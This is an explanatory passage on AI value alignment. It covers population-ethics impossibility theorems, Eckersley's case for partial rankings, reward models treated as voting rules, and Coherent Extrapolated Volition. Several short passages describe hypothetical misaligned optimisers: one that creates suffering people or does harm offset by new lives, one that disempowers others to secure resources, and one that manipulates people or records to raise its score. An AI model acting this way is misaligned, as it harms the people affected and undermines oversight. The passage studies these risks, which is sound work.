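The critical level gives the most attractive answer here, but it leads to what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding 100 people at 4, whose lives are worth living, lowers the score by 100, while adding ten people at −4 lowers it by only 90. An optimiser that had to do one or the other would therefore create the ten who suffer.

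A compromise by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by a number that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. In Arrhenius's example, the first person adds 1 to this number, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on. If the population starts as one person with welfare 100, adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34 and a score of 34 × 2.71, or about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives 49.5 × 1.9, or about 94, so by this measure it is better to add one person with negative welfare than two with positive welfare.

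If a designer tries to avoid these problems by counting only people who will exist whatever the optimiser does, the measure will conflict with most people's judgement in some cases. Suppose a woman is ill, and a child she conceives now would have a permanent disability. If she waits a few months, she will have a different child without the disability. Most people think she should wait, but the measure gives her no reason to, because neither child exists in both outcomes.

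### Four conditions that cannot all be true

Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that the trouble does not come from these particular formulas. The simplest to follow is his second, for which Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a proof of three lines. It has four conditions:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.
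- Dominance Addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off and extra people with positive welfare join them, the result is at least as good as before.
- Inequality Aversion: suppose some people are at a high level of welfare and others are at a low one. If there are enough people at the low level, it is at least as good for everybody to be at a given level in between.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.

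Each condition sounds reasonable. To see the conflict, let A be a population that meets the Quality condition, say 1,000 people at 100.

1. B has 1,000 people at 101 and another 999,000 at 1. By Dominance Addition, B is at least as good as A.
2. C has a million people at 2. By Inequality Aversion, C is at least as good as B. (If 999,000 people at the low level are not enough, use a larger number throughout.)
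3. D has a million people at 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, D is better than C.

So D is better than A. But a welfare of 3 is very low, so Quality requires A to be at least as good as D. No ranking can satisfy both conclusions if "at least as good as" carries over from one step to the next.

Every measure must therefore break at least one condition. The total breaks Quality. The average, the critical level of 5 and the minimum break Dominance Addition because they rank B below A. The philosopher Theodore Sider described, but did not endorse, a rule that gives the most weight to the happiest people, which can break Inequality Aversion.

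Parfit suggested a more appealing reason to reject Inequality Aversion. Perhaps the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, are worth more than any amount of muzak and potatoes, so no number of small gains can make up for losing them. But a series of tiny changes, each no bigger than a pinprick, can turn a wonderful day into a dull one. On this view, the series must include two almost identical kinds of day such that some number of the first is better than any number of the second.

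### Eckersley's case against a complete utility function

Eckersley (2019) concludes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that powerful AI systems should not have utility functions. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it must break one of the four conditions. By the theorem in Arrhenius (2000), it must also have at least one of six other unwelcome features, which include the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, and sometimes ranking a population below another of the same size in which everyone is worse off.

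This problem can also arise in practice. A program that divides a hospital's budget may have to weigh people's lifespan and health against how many children they can have.

Eckersley considers several responses to this problem. Learning the measure from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, and people's answers contain the same conflicts. Mixing total and average welfare fails because, in a mixture that seems sensible for today's population, the average might stop mattering once the population is much larger. A designer could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into an optimiser while people disagree so much about which to accept.

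He prefers a partial ranking, in which some outcomes are incomparable. A condition is then "uncertain" if it requires one population to be at least as good as another but the two are incomparable.

Eckersley proves that at least two of the four conditions must be uncertain if none is to be violated outright. If only Quality were uncertain, the other three conditions would hold and together make D better than A. A and D would then be comparable, and the ranking would violate Quality. The same reasoning applies to each of the four conditions, because the other three always imply the opposite of what it requires.

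A range of critical levels, here from 0 to 5, gives a ranking of this kind. One population counts as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every critical level in the range.

| Population | Score at critical level 0 | Score at critical level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| B: 1,000 at 101 and 999,000 at 1 | 1,100,000 | −3,900,000 |
| C: 1,000,000 at 2 | 2,000,000 | −3,000,000 |
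| D: 1,000,000 at 3 | 3,000,000 | −2,000,000 |

At every level, D is better than C and C is better than B. But A is the worst at level 0 and the best at level 5, so it is incomparable with the other three. Quality and Dominance Addition are both uncertain, and the ranking satisfies the other two conditions.

The minimum of two uncertain conditions depends on how Dominance Addition is worded. Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually states it more weakly, requiring only that B is not worse than A, and Eckersley's summary does the same. If A and B are incomparable, B is not worse than A, so the ranking satisfies the weaker condition and leaves only Quality uncertain. Eckersley's proof needs every condition to require a definite ranking.

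He also considers a machine that gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that A is better than D. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of *n* steps, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

### What to do when the ranking has no answer

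A machine with a partial ranking still has to do something when its options are incomparable. Eckersley lists six possibilities:

- do nothing
- ask people for guidance
- choose at random
- search harder for an option that is clearly better
- treat the options as equally good
- do research to find out which is better.

He says none of them is ideal, but some will be workable, depending on the application. Doing nothing also has consequences, which may not be comparable with those of acting. People may be no more able than the machine to decide between the options. Research could give people better reasons to abandon one of the conditions, but it can't find a complete ranking that satisfies all four.

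Treating incomparable options as equally good can lead to a definite loss. If the machine treats A as just as good as both C and D, it may exchange D for A and later A for C. It then has C, a million people at 2, when it could have kept D, a million at 3. Choosing at random can have the same result over several decisions, unless the machine keeps a record of the options it has given up.

Probabilities make decisions easier. Eckersley suggests that the machine could take the action most likely to be best if that action is more likely than the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

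A partial ranking can also allow too much harm. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* objects that, with a range of critical levels, even lives containing nothing good or bad can "swallow up and neutralize goodness and badness". With the range from 0 to 5, suppose an optimiser does 150 units of harm to existing people and also creates 100 people at welfare level 2. The harm alone would be a change for the worse, but the combined change scores +50 at critical level 0 and −450 at critical level 5, so the ranking does not count it as worse. An optimiser that was free to do anything not definitely worse could therefore do a great deal of harm if it also created enough such people.

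Eckersley hopes that uncertainty about objectives would make machines safer. He conjectures that a powerful agent certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while an uncertain one will do so only if those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and one difficulty is that different objectives can require the same resources. A machine uncertain whether to make paperclips or staples needs metal for either, so people who want to keep the metal threaten both objectives.

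### Objections to leaving gaps

Arrhenius anticipated the appeal to incomparability in 2000 and admitted that his theorem of that year requires a complete ranking. But he asked why populations should be incomparable if welfare is all that matters and we can compare one person's welfare with another's. He also proved a theorem for partial rankings in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011). That theorem is consistent with Eckersley's claim, which is only that a partial ranking can leave the conditions uncertain, not that it can satisfy them. Whether that is enough depends on why someone wanted the condition. A person who finds the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant thinks that A is better than D, and a ranking that leaves the two incomparable doesn't include that judgment.

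*What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) gives another objection, based on gambles. Suppose everyone who exists will have an equally good life. The first gamble has a 50% chance of producing Jo, Kim and Lee and a 50% chance of producing only Jo. The second has a 50% chance of producing Jo and Kim and a 50% chance of producing Jo and Lee. In both, Jo is certain to exist, and Kim and Lee each have a 50% chance of existing. No one's prospects differ, so the gambles seem equally good. If Jo's life would be slightly better in the first, then the first is better.

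Suppose that populations of different sizes are incomparable. The first gamble is then better than the second, although none of its possible results is at least as good as any result of the second. Lederman and colleagues think this is implausible, and they prove that anyone who rules it out and accepts some other assumptions must have a complete ranking with a single critical level. A defender of partial rankings can reply that the principle ruling it out is new and less obvious than it looks, because the first gamble is better on account of everyone's chances taken together, which no single result shows.

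### Accepting an unwelcome conclusion

Other philosophers would keep the complete ranking and give up a condition, most often Quality. They can treat Arrhenius's theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, since the other conditions lead to it. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists agreed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues) that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though they did not all accept the conclusion themselves.

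Some of them doubt that our intuitions about the case are reliable. People can't really imagine the difference between a million lives and a trillion, and they are bad at seeing how small amounts add up. They may imagine themselves in the happy population and so favour it for selfish reasons. They may also think of a life barely worth living as a bad life, though by definition it is good for the person who lives it. Parfit himself came to think it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible.

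Adding up welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion and also to what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A thousand people in torment at −100 each, together with 300,000 people at 1, have a total welfare of 200,000. That is twice the total for 1,000 people at 100, so the first population ranks as better. The philosopher Knutsson would instead reject the assumption that one person's happiness can counterbalance another's suffering. This blocks the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but a strict version seems to imply that an empty planet is better than one with a billion happy people and a single person whose life is bad.

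Zuber and colleagues also point out that such enormous populations may never be possible, so theories that disagree about them may agree about every real decision. This is much more reassuring for a government choosing a climate policy than for the designer of an optimiser that might settle other planets or create billions of artificial minds. Such an optimiser could make an enormous population possible, and an objective of total welfare would favour doing so.

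People still have to choose when the ranking is partial. If the machine asks them whether to settle a planet with A or with D, they have to pick one or leave the planet empty. But they can decide about that planet without committing the machine to the same answer elsewhere.

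## Learning the measure from people's comparisons

To train a chatbot, AI companies have people compare answers. The companies then fit a reward model to those choices and train the chatbot to score well on it. They rarely write down a social welfare function, but people disagree, so fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices is itself a way of combining their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about this method and its alternatives.

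### From choices to scores

An annotator, the person who does the comparing, reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one. Most companies then use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of annotators choose A, the best lead for A is about 0.41, because that lead gives A a 60% chance. A bigger lead would fit the majority's choices better but the minority's worse, and would make the overall fit worse.

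In practice, a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot. Ideally, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(s × r), where r is the answer's score and s is how strongly the training favours high scores. If A and B started equally likely and s is 10, a lead of 0.41 makes A about 58 times as likely as B, so the 60% majority gets its preferred answer 98% of the time.

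The formula suits questions where everyone judges by the same standard but sometimes makes mistakes, such as which of two answers has the better arithmetic. If the question is whether advice to a grieving person should be blunt or gentle, the 40% may have a different preference. The formula treats both kinds of disagreement as noise and produces one score for everyone.

### Why the scores follow a voting rule

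The example about Arrow's theorem gave two points for a first choice and one for a second, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An equivalent way to calculate an answer's Borda score is to take the share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers, and average those shares. If a reward model can give every answer any score, and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly by Borda score. Ernst Zermelo published the central equation behind this result in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

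The proof has two steps:

1. Add up the shares of people who prefer A to each other answer, and the shares that the formula predicts. If the actual total were higher, raising A's score slightly would improve the fit. If it were lower, lowering A's score would. At the best fit, the two totals are therefore equal.
2. Suppose A has a higher score than B. The formula predicts that A beats B more than half the time, and that A beats any third answer more often than B does. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's. By step 1 its actual total is higher too, and so is its Borda score.

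The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A gets 51% against each of the others, so its Borda score, the average of those shares, is 51%. B gets 49% against A and 100% against C, which averages 74.5%, so B wins although a majority prefers A. This compromise may be welcome, but critics complain that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones.

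Many companies replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting, because they regard the minority's votes as noise. This discards the votes of the 49%, and Halpern and colleagues point out that it also changes the voting rule. The scores now follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and A comes first.

### Near-copies of an answer

The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition, so adding an answer can change the order of two others. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C, and 85% prefer B to C. A's Borda score, its average across its two comparisons, is 65%, and B's is 62.5%. If we add a paraphrase of C that people treat just as they treat C, A's score becomes (60 + 70 + 70) ÷ 3, or 66.7%, and B's becomes (40 + 85 + 85) ÷ 3, or 70%. B now ranks above A, even though people's preferences between A and B haven't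 changed.

Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how often each kind of answer happened to appear. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closest to it. C and its paraphrase then split C's weight, and A stays ahead. But a designer still has to decide which answers count as close. The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers, which would be false if the designer's measure put "take two tablets" close to "take twelve tablets".

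### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model whose scores can each be set independently never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third answer also prefers A to it, so A has the higher Borda score. The scores of real reward models can't be set independently, because the same parameters determine all of them.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee then fails. In the paper's model, each answer's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. For the Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar methods, the paper constructs a case in which the best-fitting weights rank one answer below another even though everybody prefers the first.

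Their construction uses three answers and a near-copy of each. Here is a version with numbers, in which the features are length and accuracy, on scales where zero is an arbitrary point:

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Length of near-copy | Accuracy of near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose 60% of people like both length and accuracy but give accuracy twice the weight, while 40% care only about brevity. The majority prefers long answers to medium ones and medium answers to short ones, and the minority prefers the reverse. Now suppose the short answer has a near-copy that is slightly shorter but more accurate. Everyone prefers the near-copy to the original, the majority because the extra accuracy outweighs the lost length and the minority because it is shorter.

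The best-fitting weights are about 0.26 for length and 0.01 for accuracy. The near-copy therefore scores about 0.0025 less than the short answer, even though everybody prefers the near-copy.

This happens because two weights have to fit all the comparisons at once. The majority is 60% whether people compare long with medium, medium with short, or long with short. Evenly spaced scores fit those votes best, and length alone provides even spacing. More weight on accuracy would widen only the gap between medium and short, which would fit the votes less well. The unanimous comparison is evidence for more weight on accuracy, but its two answers are so similar that changing the weights hardly affects the predicted choice between them. Making both weights huge would not help, because the formula would then predict near-certainty where people split 60 to 40.

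Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this limit to a budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve very different answers. They prove that the same failure can occur with more flexible scoring functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer and limited parameters. They expect the same of the much larger networks that companies use, but haven't proved it.

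These proofs show that a reversal can happen, but not how often. The reversed answers are also nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. The danger is that strong optimisation may push a chatbot much further in the same direction. In the example, making an answer one unit longer and one unit less accurate raises its score by about 0.25, even though everybody would dislike the change.

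Thousands of annotators rarely all agree, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "voters" can also be a company's written principles. An answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another ranks lower under both a principle of helpfulness and a principle of harmlessness. With only a few principles, such agreement should be common, and a reward model that contradicted it would be plainly faulty.

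### Enforcing agreement

Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that respects unanimous preferences. It fills the ranking one place at a time. An answer is eligible for a place if putting it there neither contradicts a unanimous preference nor requires a ranking that no set of weights on the features could produce. The place goes to the eligible answer that beats the most other answers by majority vote. The rule is sure to work only if, for each person, some set of weights reproduces that person's ranking.

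Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting method and change the data. They prove that weighted-sum scores match every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions of difference equally and all the differences are the same size. In the example, comparing short with its near-copy would then have as much influence as comparing long with short. Equalising the sizes is simple arithmetic, but covering all directions may require new comparisons. Even with such data, the scores can contradict a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault, because strict majority rule would switch entirely from one group's wishes to another's when support moved from 49% to 51%.

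A third approach, from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), measures how far the scores would have to depart from a weighted sum to satisfy people's preferences. It allows a separate adjustment to each answer's score and finds the smallest total adjustment that satisfies all the unanimous and majority preferences. Where majority preferences are circular, it drops some to break the circle. In the example, raising the near-copy's score by slightly more than 0.0025 would put it ahead of the short answer. Nasipuri and colleagues also note an easily corrected wrong value in the proof by Ge and colleagues.

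A new answer has no adjustment, however, so only the weights can be used to judge it. Nasipuri and colleagues add a penalty for each comparison the weights get wrong. On a set of real preferences called *Machine Deliberation*, the resulting weights violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than standard fitting did, a real improvement that still left about five sixths of the violations.

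### What choices hide

Even a reward model that respected every unanimous preference would lack a basic piece of information, which is how much each choice matters to the person making it. Suppose people value two answers as follows:

| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. But B's average welfare is far higher, because the majority barely cares and the minority cares a lot. The votes would be the same if the 60% valued B at 0 and the 40% valued A at 0.9, but then A would be much better, with an average of 0.96 against 0.4.

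People's hesitation can supply some of the missing information. In Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1, and the chance that they choose A over B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

The parameter β measures how closely choices follow utilities. People choose almost at random when β is close to 0, and almost always choose the option with higher utility when β is very large, even if the difference is tiny.

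In the table, if β is 30, people in the 60% group choose A 95% of the time. The others almost always choose B, so A wins with 57% of all choices. If β is 10, the 60% group choose A only 73% of the time, so A's share falls to 44% and B wins, as it should. Some noise helps here because people who care little are less consistent, so their choices partly cancel out.

### How much welfare a method can lose

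Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest possible average utility by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. The distortion is the largest this ratio can be for any population. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always achieves the highest possible average utility. In the table, choosing A when B was available gives a ratio of 0.94 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6.

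For large β, their main results are roughly these:

| Method | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method that gets one comparison per person | at least β/2 |
| Standard training, free to change the chatbot | between β and β²/4 |
| Standard training, kept close to the original chatbot | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback, with or without that restriction | β/2 |

If β is 10, Nash learning guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible average utility, while standard training without the restriction guarantees only a twenty-fifth. The results for standard training also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have a similar weakness because they rank chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' choices.

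An example shows why no method can do better than β/2. Suppose β is 10 and there are a thousand answers. About 4.8% of people value answer X at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values X at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. When X is compared with another answer, the small group almost always chooses X, while everyone else chooses the other answer only 52.5% of the time, so the overall split is 50 to 50. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split 50 to 50. No method can pick out X from such data, although its average utility is about five times that of any other answer. But the difference in average utility is only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so high distortion doesn't have to mean a large loss of welfare.

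The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the chatbot can give. Suppose β is again 10 and nearly every comparison involves a popular answer C. 99.98% of people value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the other 0.02% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but B's few supporters give it slightly more wins than A, so B gets the higher score. If the original chatbot almost never produces C, the restriction prevents training from making C common. Training that optimises the score hard enough then replaces A with B, and average utility falls from 0.1 to 0.0002, a factor of 500.

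Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared answers come from the original chatbot. This example would not arise in that case, because C would rarely appear in the comparisons.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning trains a chatbot without giving each answer a score. It uses people's comparisons to predict which of two answers to the same prompt a random person would prefer. It then looks for a version of the chatbot whose answers would win at least half the time against those of every other version. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium of this contest between versions and is unrelated to Nash welfare, the product of everyone's welfare.

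If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, Nash learning always gives that answer. If majority preferences among three answers form a cycle with equal margins, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time, while a reward model has to score them on a single scale.

The guarantee of a fifth has a short proof. When β is 10, the chance that someone prefers answer x to answer y is never more than about

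0.5 + 2.5 × utility of x − 0.5 × utility of y

The same limit holds for averages over people and answers. Let x be the Nash version's answers and y the answers of the version with the highest average utility. The Nash version wins at least half the time, so 2.5 times its average utility is at least 0.5 times the highest average. Its average utility is therefore at least a fifth of the highest.

Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee, but it does not measure how strongly people feel. In the 60–40 example with firm choices, it selects A, as standard training does. Near-copies of an answer can change its result, however close they are, although exact copies do not.

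### Two comparisons from each person

Companies could also collect better information. Suppose that in Northtown, half the people want long, formal answers and half want short, casual ones. In Southtown, half want long, casual answers and half want short, formal ones. Each preference an answer meets is worth 1 to that person. A long, formal answer is then worth 2 to half of Northtown and 0 to the other half, but 1 to everyone in Southtown. The average is the same in both towns, but a designer who cares about equality would choose that answer only for Southtown, because a long, casual answer would be worth 1 to everyone in Northtown.

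If each person makes one comparison, the data from the two towns look identical. Everyone shares a town with someone who wants the exact opposite, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. If each person makes two comparisons, one about length and one about tone, the towns are easy to tell apart, because people who choose long answers also choose formal ones in Northtown and casual ones in Southtown.

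Halpern and colleagues report proofs that this holds more generally when utilities are weighted sums of features. One comparison per person cannot show which of two answers an egalitarian should prefer. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the population's full mix of preferences, and the designer can then apply any social welfare function. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can provide the same information, and the time they take to decide may show how strongly they feel. Linking two choices by the same person requires a record of who made each choice, information that standard training ignores.

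### Comparing objectives on real choices

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used such records to work out who would gain and lose under different objectives. Their data cover four kinds of decision:

- Kidney allocation: people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given five facts such as years on the waiting list. Each person made about 400 choices.
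- Food distribution: 19 people with a stake in the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about which organisation should get a donation.
- Model answers: 2,387 annotators each compared at least 20 pairs of chatbot responses.
- Trolley problems: participants in the online Moral Machine experiment chose which of two groups a vehicle should spare. The study kept those with 100 to 500 responses.

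The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each person's choices. They measured each person's welfare as the utility gained over what a machine choosing at random would give them. Their benchmark was a machine that always picks the option with the highest average utility. They compared it with "random dictatorship", which picks a person at random for each question and does what that person would choose. Nobody can gain from lying about their preferences under random dictatorship.

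| Decision | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Model answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. If 80% of people prefer one of two options and everyone cares equally, the benchmark always picks that option, while random dictatorship picks it 80% of the time. Random dictatorship's gain over a coin toss is then 40% smaller than the benchmark's.

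These figures are also relevant to standard training, which Wojtowicz and colleagues prove has the same average effect as random dictatorship if annotators choose without noise, all contribute equally to every question, and the machine picks each option with the probability given by the fitted formula. With noisy choices, annotators can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But a chatbot pushed hard towards the highest score nearly always picks the top option, so the percentages are not estimates of what today's chatbots lose.

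Average welfare also conceals large differences between people. For model answers, the benchmark, standard training and random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than choosing at random would have. Setting a minimum for everyone's welfare removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Most of this fall came from protecting a small number of people. When choices closely followed preferences, random dictatorship gave the most even results in all four kinds of decision, so a designer who prioritises the worst off might accept its lower average.

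The results depend on weighted sums being a fair description of what people want. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding squared features, which clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. A machine that ignored the squared features would have lost at most 4% of welfare in any of the four cases.

Comparing strength of feeling between people is harder. The study infers it from how consistently each person's choices follow the features. People in the kidney study changed their answer 6.9% of the time when they saw the same question again. The calculation gives less weight to someone who changes answers often, whether because they don't care much, are tired or find the question agonising.

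## Testing two complete proposals: extrapolated volition and human power

Two proposals, more ambitious than a reward model, would give a powerful machine a complete objective. In one, the machine works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The other ignores what people actually want and measures how much they can bring about.

The failures of simpler measures suggest six tests for such proposals:

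- **Best world:** What does the highest-scoring world look like, including worlds that nobody would think of proposing?
- **Manipulation:** Can the machine raise the score by altering people or the measurement?
- **Unanimity:** If everyone prefers one outcome to another, does the measure rank it higher?
- **Inequality and population:** How does the measure treat unequal shares and changes in the number of people?
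- **Knowledge:** What must the machine know to calculate the score?
- **Correction:** If the measure turns out to be wrong, can anyone still change it?

A measure could pass all six and still fail in some way that nobody thought to test.

### What people would want if they knew more

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Volition in this sense is much like an informed desire.

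Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on the volition of all humanity, in much harder cases than Fred's. It would start from a model of each living person's mind and work out what that person would want after four changes:

- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster and better, so they find solutions they would otherwise have missed.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so the machine doesn't count it as part of his volition.
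- They have grown up further together, arguing with and influencing each other instead of thinking alone.

The machine would act only where the resulting wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. It would also apply the method to the method itself. If Fred would not want one of his desires to count, the machine would leave it out, and if people would prefer another method of extrapolation, the machine would adopt that one.

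Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can be a poor guide. "Spread" means the machine can't predict which of several things a person would end up wanting. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a greatly changed future self incomprehensible.

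A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could count for more towards coherence than a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine therefore has to compare how strongly different people feel, and Yudkowsky gives no scale for doing so.

He first proposed that the machine should need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Within two days he had doubts, because requiring broad agreement could make a bad starting method too hard to replace. The published essay includes both views, so it doesn't guarantee that the machine would be this cautious.

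Yudkowsky came to see the whole proposal as a starting point. The machine would first find out what people would want to replace the proposal with, which might be a constitution, a different method or no AI of this kind at all.

### Reasons for leaving the answer to the machine

Programmers who write down a list of values are likely to leave something out. Yudkowsky imagines a machine given ten moral commandments, though human psychology has hundreds of drives. It might take away people's liberty to keep them safe, because liberty was not on the list. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, likewise recommends building a system that discovers the goals people would want on reflection, rather than programming in a particular moral theory.

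Moral opinions also change. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online reference article, points out that the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. People today may be making equally bad mistakes, which a machine with a fixed list would preserve. Extrapolation might uncover such mistakes, as it uncovers Fred's mistake about the box.

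In his argument from fairness, Yudkowsky considers what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present convictions and to include everybody in the extrapolation. He thinks they would give him the same advice, and concludes that he should follow it. Rival groups would also have less reason to fight over who programs a machine built this way, although a group certain of its own views might still reject this design.

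### No fixed method of extrapolation

The result may depend on how the machine extrapolates. The order in which someone hears arguments can affect what he comes to believe, and a man who wishes he were both gentler and more ruthless could develop in either direction. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting methods might lead to different results, each the best by its own standard. He would be content with any result that made a good place to live, but then something other than the extrapolation has to determine which places are good.

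The machine needs a definition of wisdom before it can ask what a wiser Fred would want. It could ask what Fred would call wise if he knew more, then put the question to the Fred who fits that description, and repeat, but each round takes it further from the real Fred. It must also distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain. Arbital would draw this line using conditions that people would endorse, and the machine would again have to work out what those are.

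The proposal does better on manipulation of living people. On Arbital's account, taking a pill that made you want to murder children would not make murder right, because what is right for you depends on the mind you have now. A machine that works from such a fixed starting point gains nothing by persuading people to want less or by falsifying a record of their wishes. In a June 2004 message, Yudkowsky explained that the machine defines itself as approximating people's volition, rather than using that volition as data. However, he also wanted it to leave some questions open until people had decided them, and a powerful machine could influence those decisions while it waited.

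### Whether people would agree, and which people

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems: such a system would be very hard to build, and human values may not converge. Yudkowsky hoped that many disagreements rest on false beliefs or bad reasoning and would shrink once these were corrected. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other have opposing wishes, while goodwill adds up, because people who love everyone support each other's wishes. If people still didn't agree, the machine could try a very small number of other definitions of what humanity wants, and should shut down safely if those failed too.

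This is a reason for hope, but the evidence is limited. Philosophers who have thought about the Repugnant Conclusion for decades still disagree about it, though they might agree if they knew more than anyone does now.

Even if people's extrapolated volitions agreed, the outcome might not be good. Yudkowsky admitted that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish after extrapolation. That majority might allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious minds and torture them, or it might deny the other 20% any say. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

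Only living humans enter the initial calculation, and their extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees are included. Infants are a difficult case because the expectation that a six-month-old will become an adult comes from genes and parents, and may not correspond to anything in the infant's own mind. Extrapolating that mind alone might produce a strange "super-infant" instead of an adult. This is one reason Yudkowsky doesn't start by extrapolating each person separately. He also argues that a collective decision could later switch to individual ones, but separate individuals could never redesign the rules between them.

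Extrapolated volition gives people's present wishes less protection than their considered ones, even when everyone shares the same present wish. If everyone on Earth asked for box A, the machine could still give them box B because they would prefer it on reflection.

### Checking the answer before it is too late

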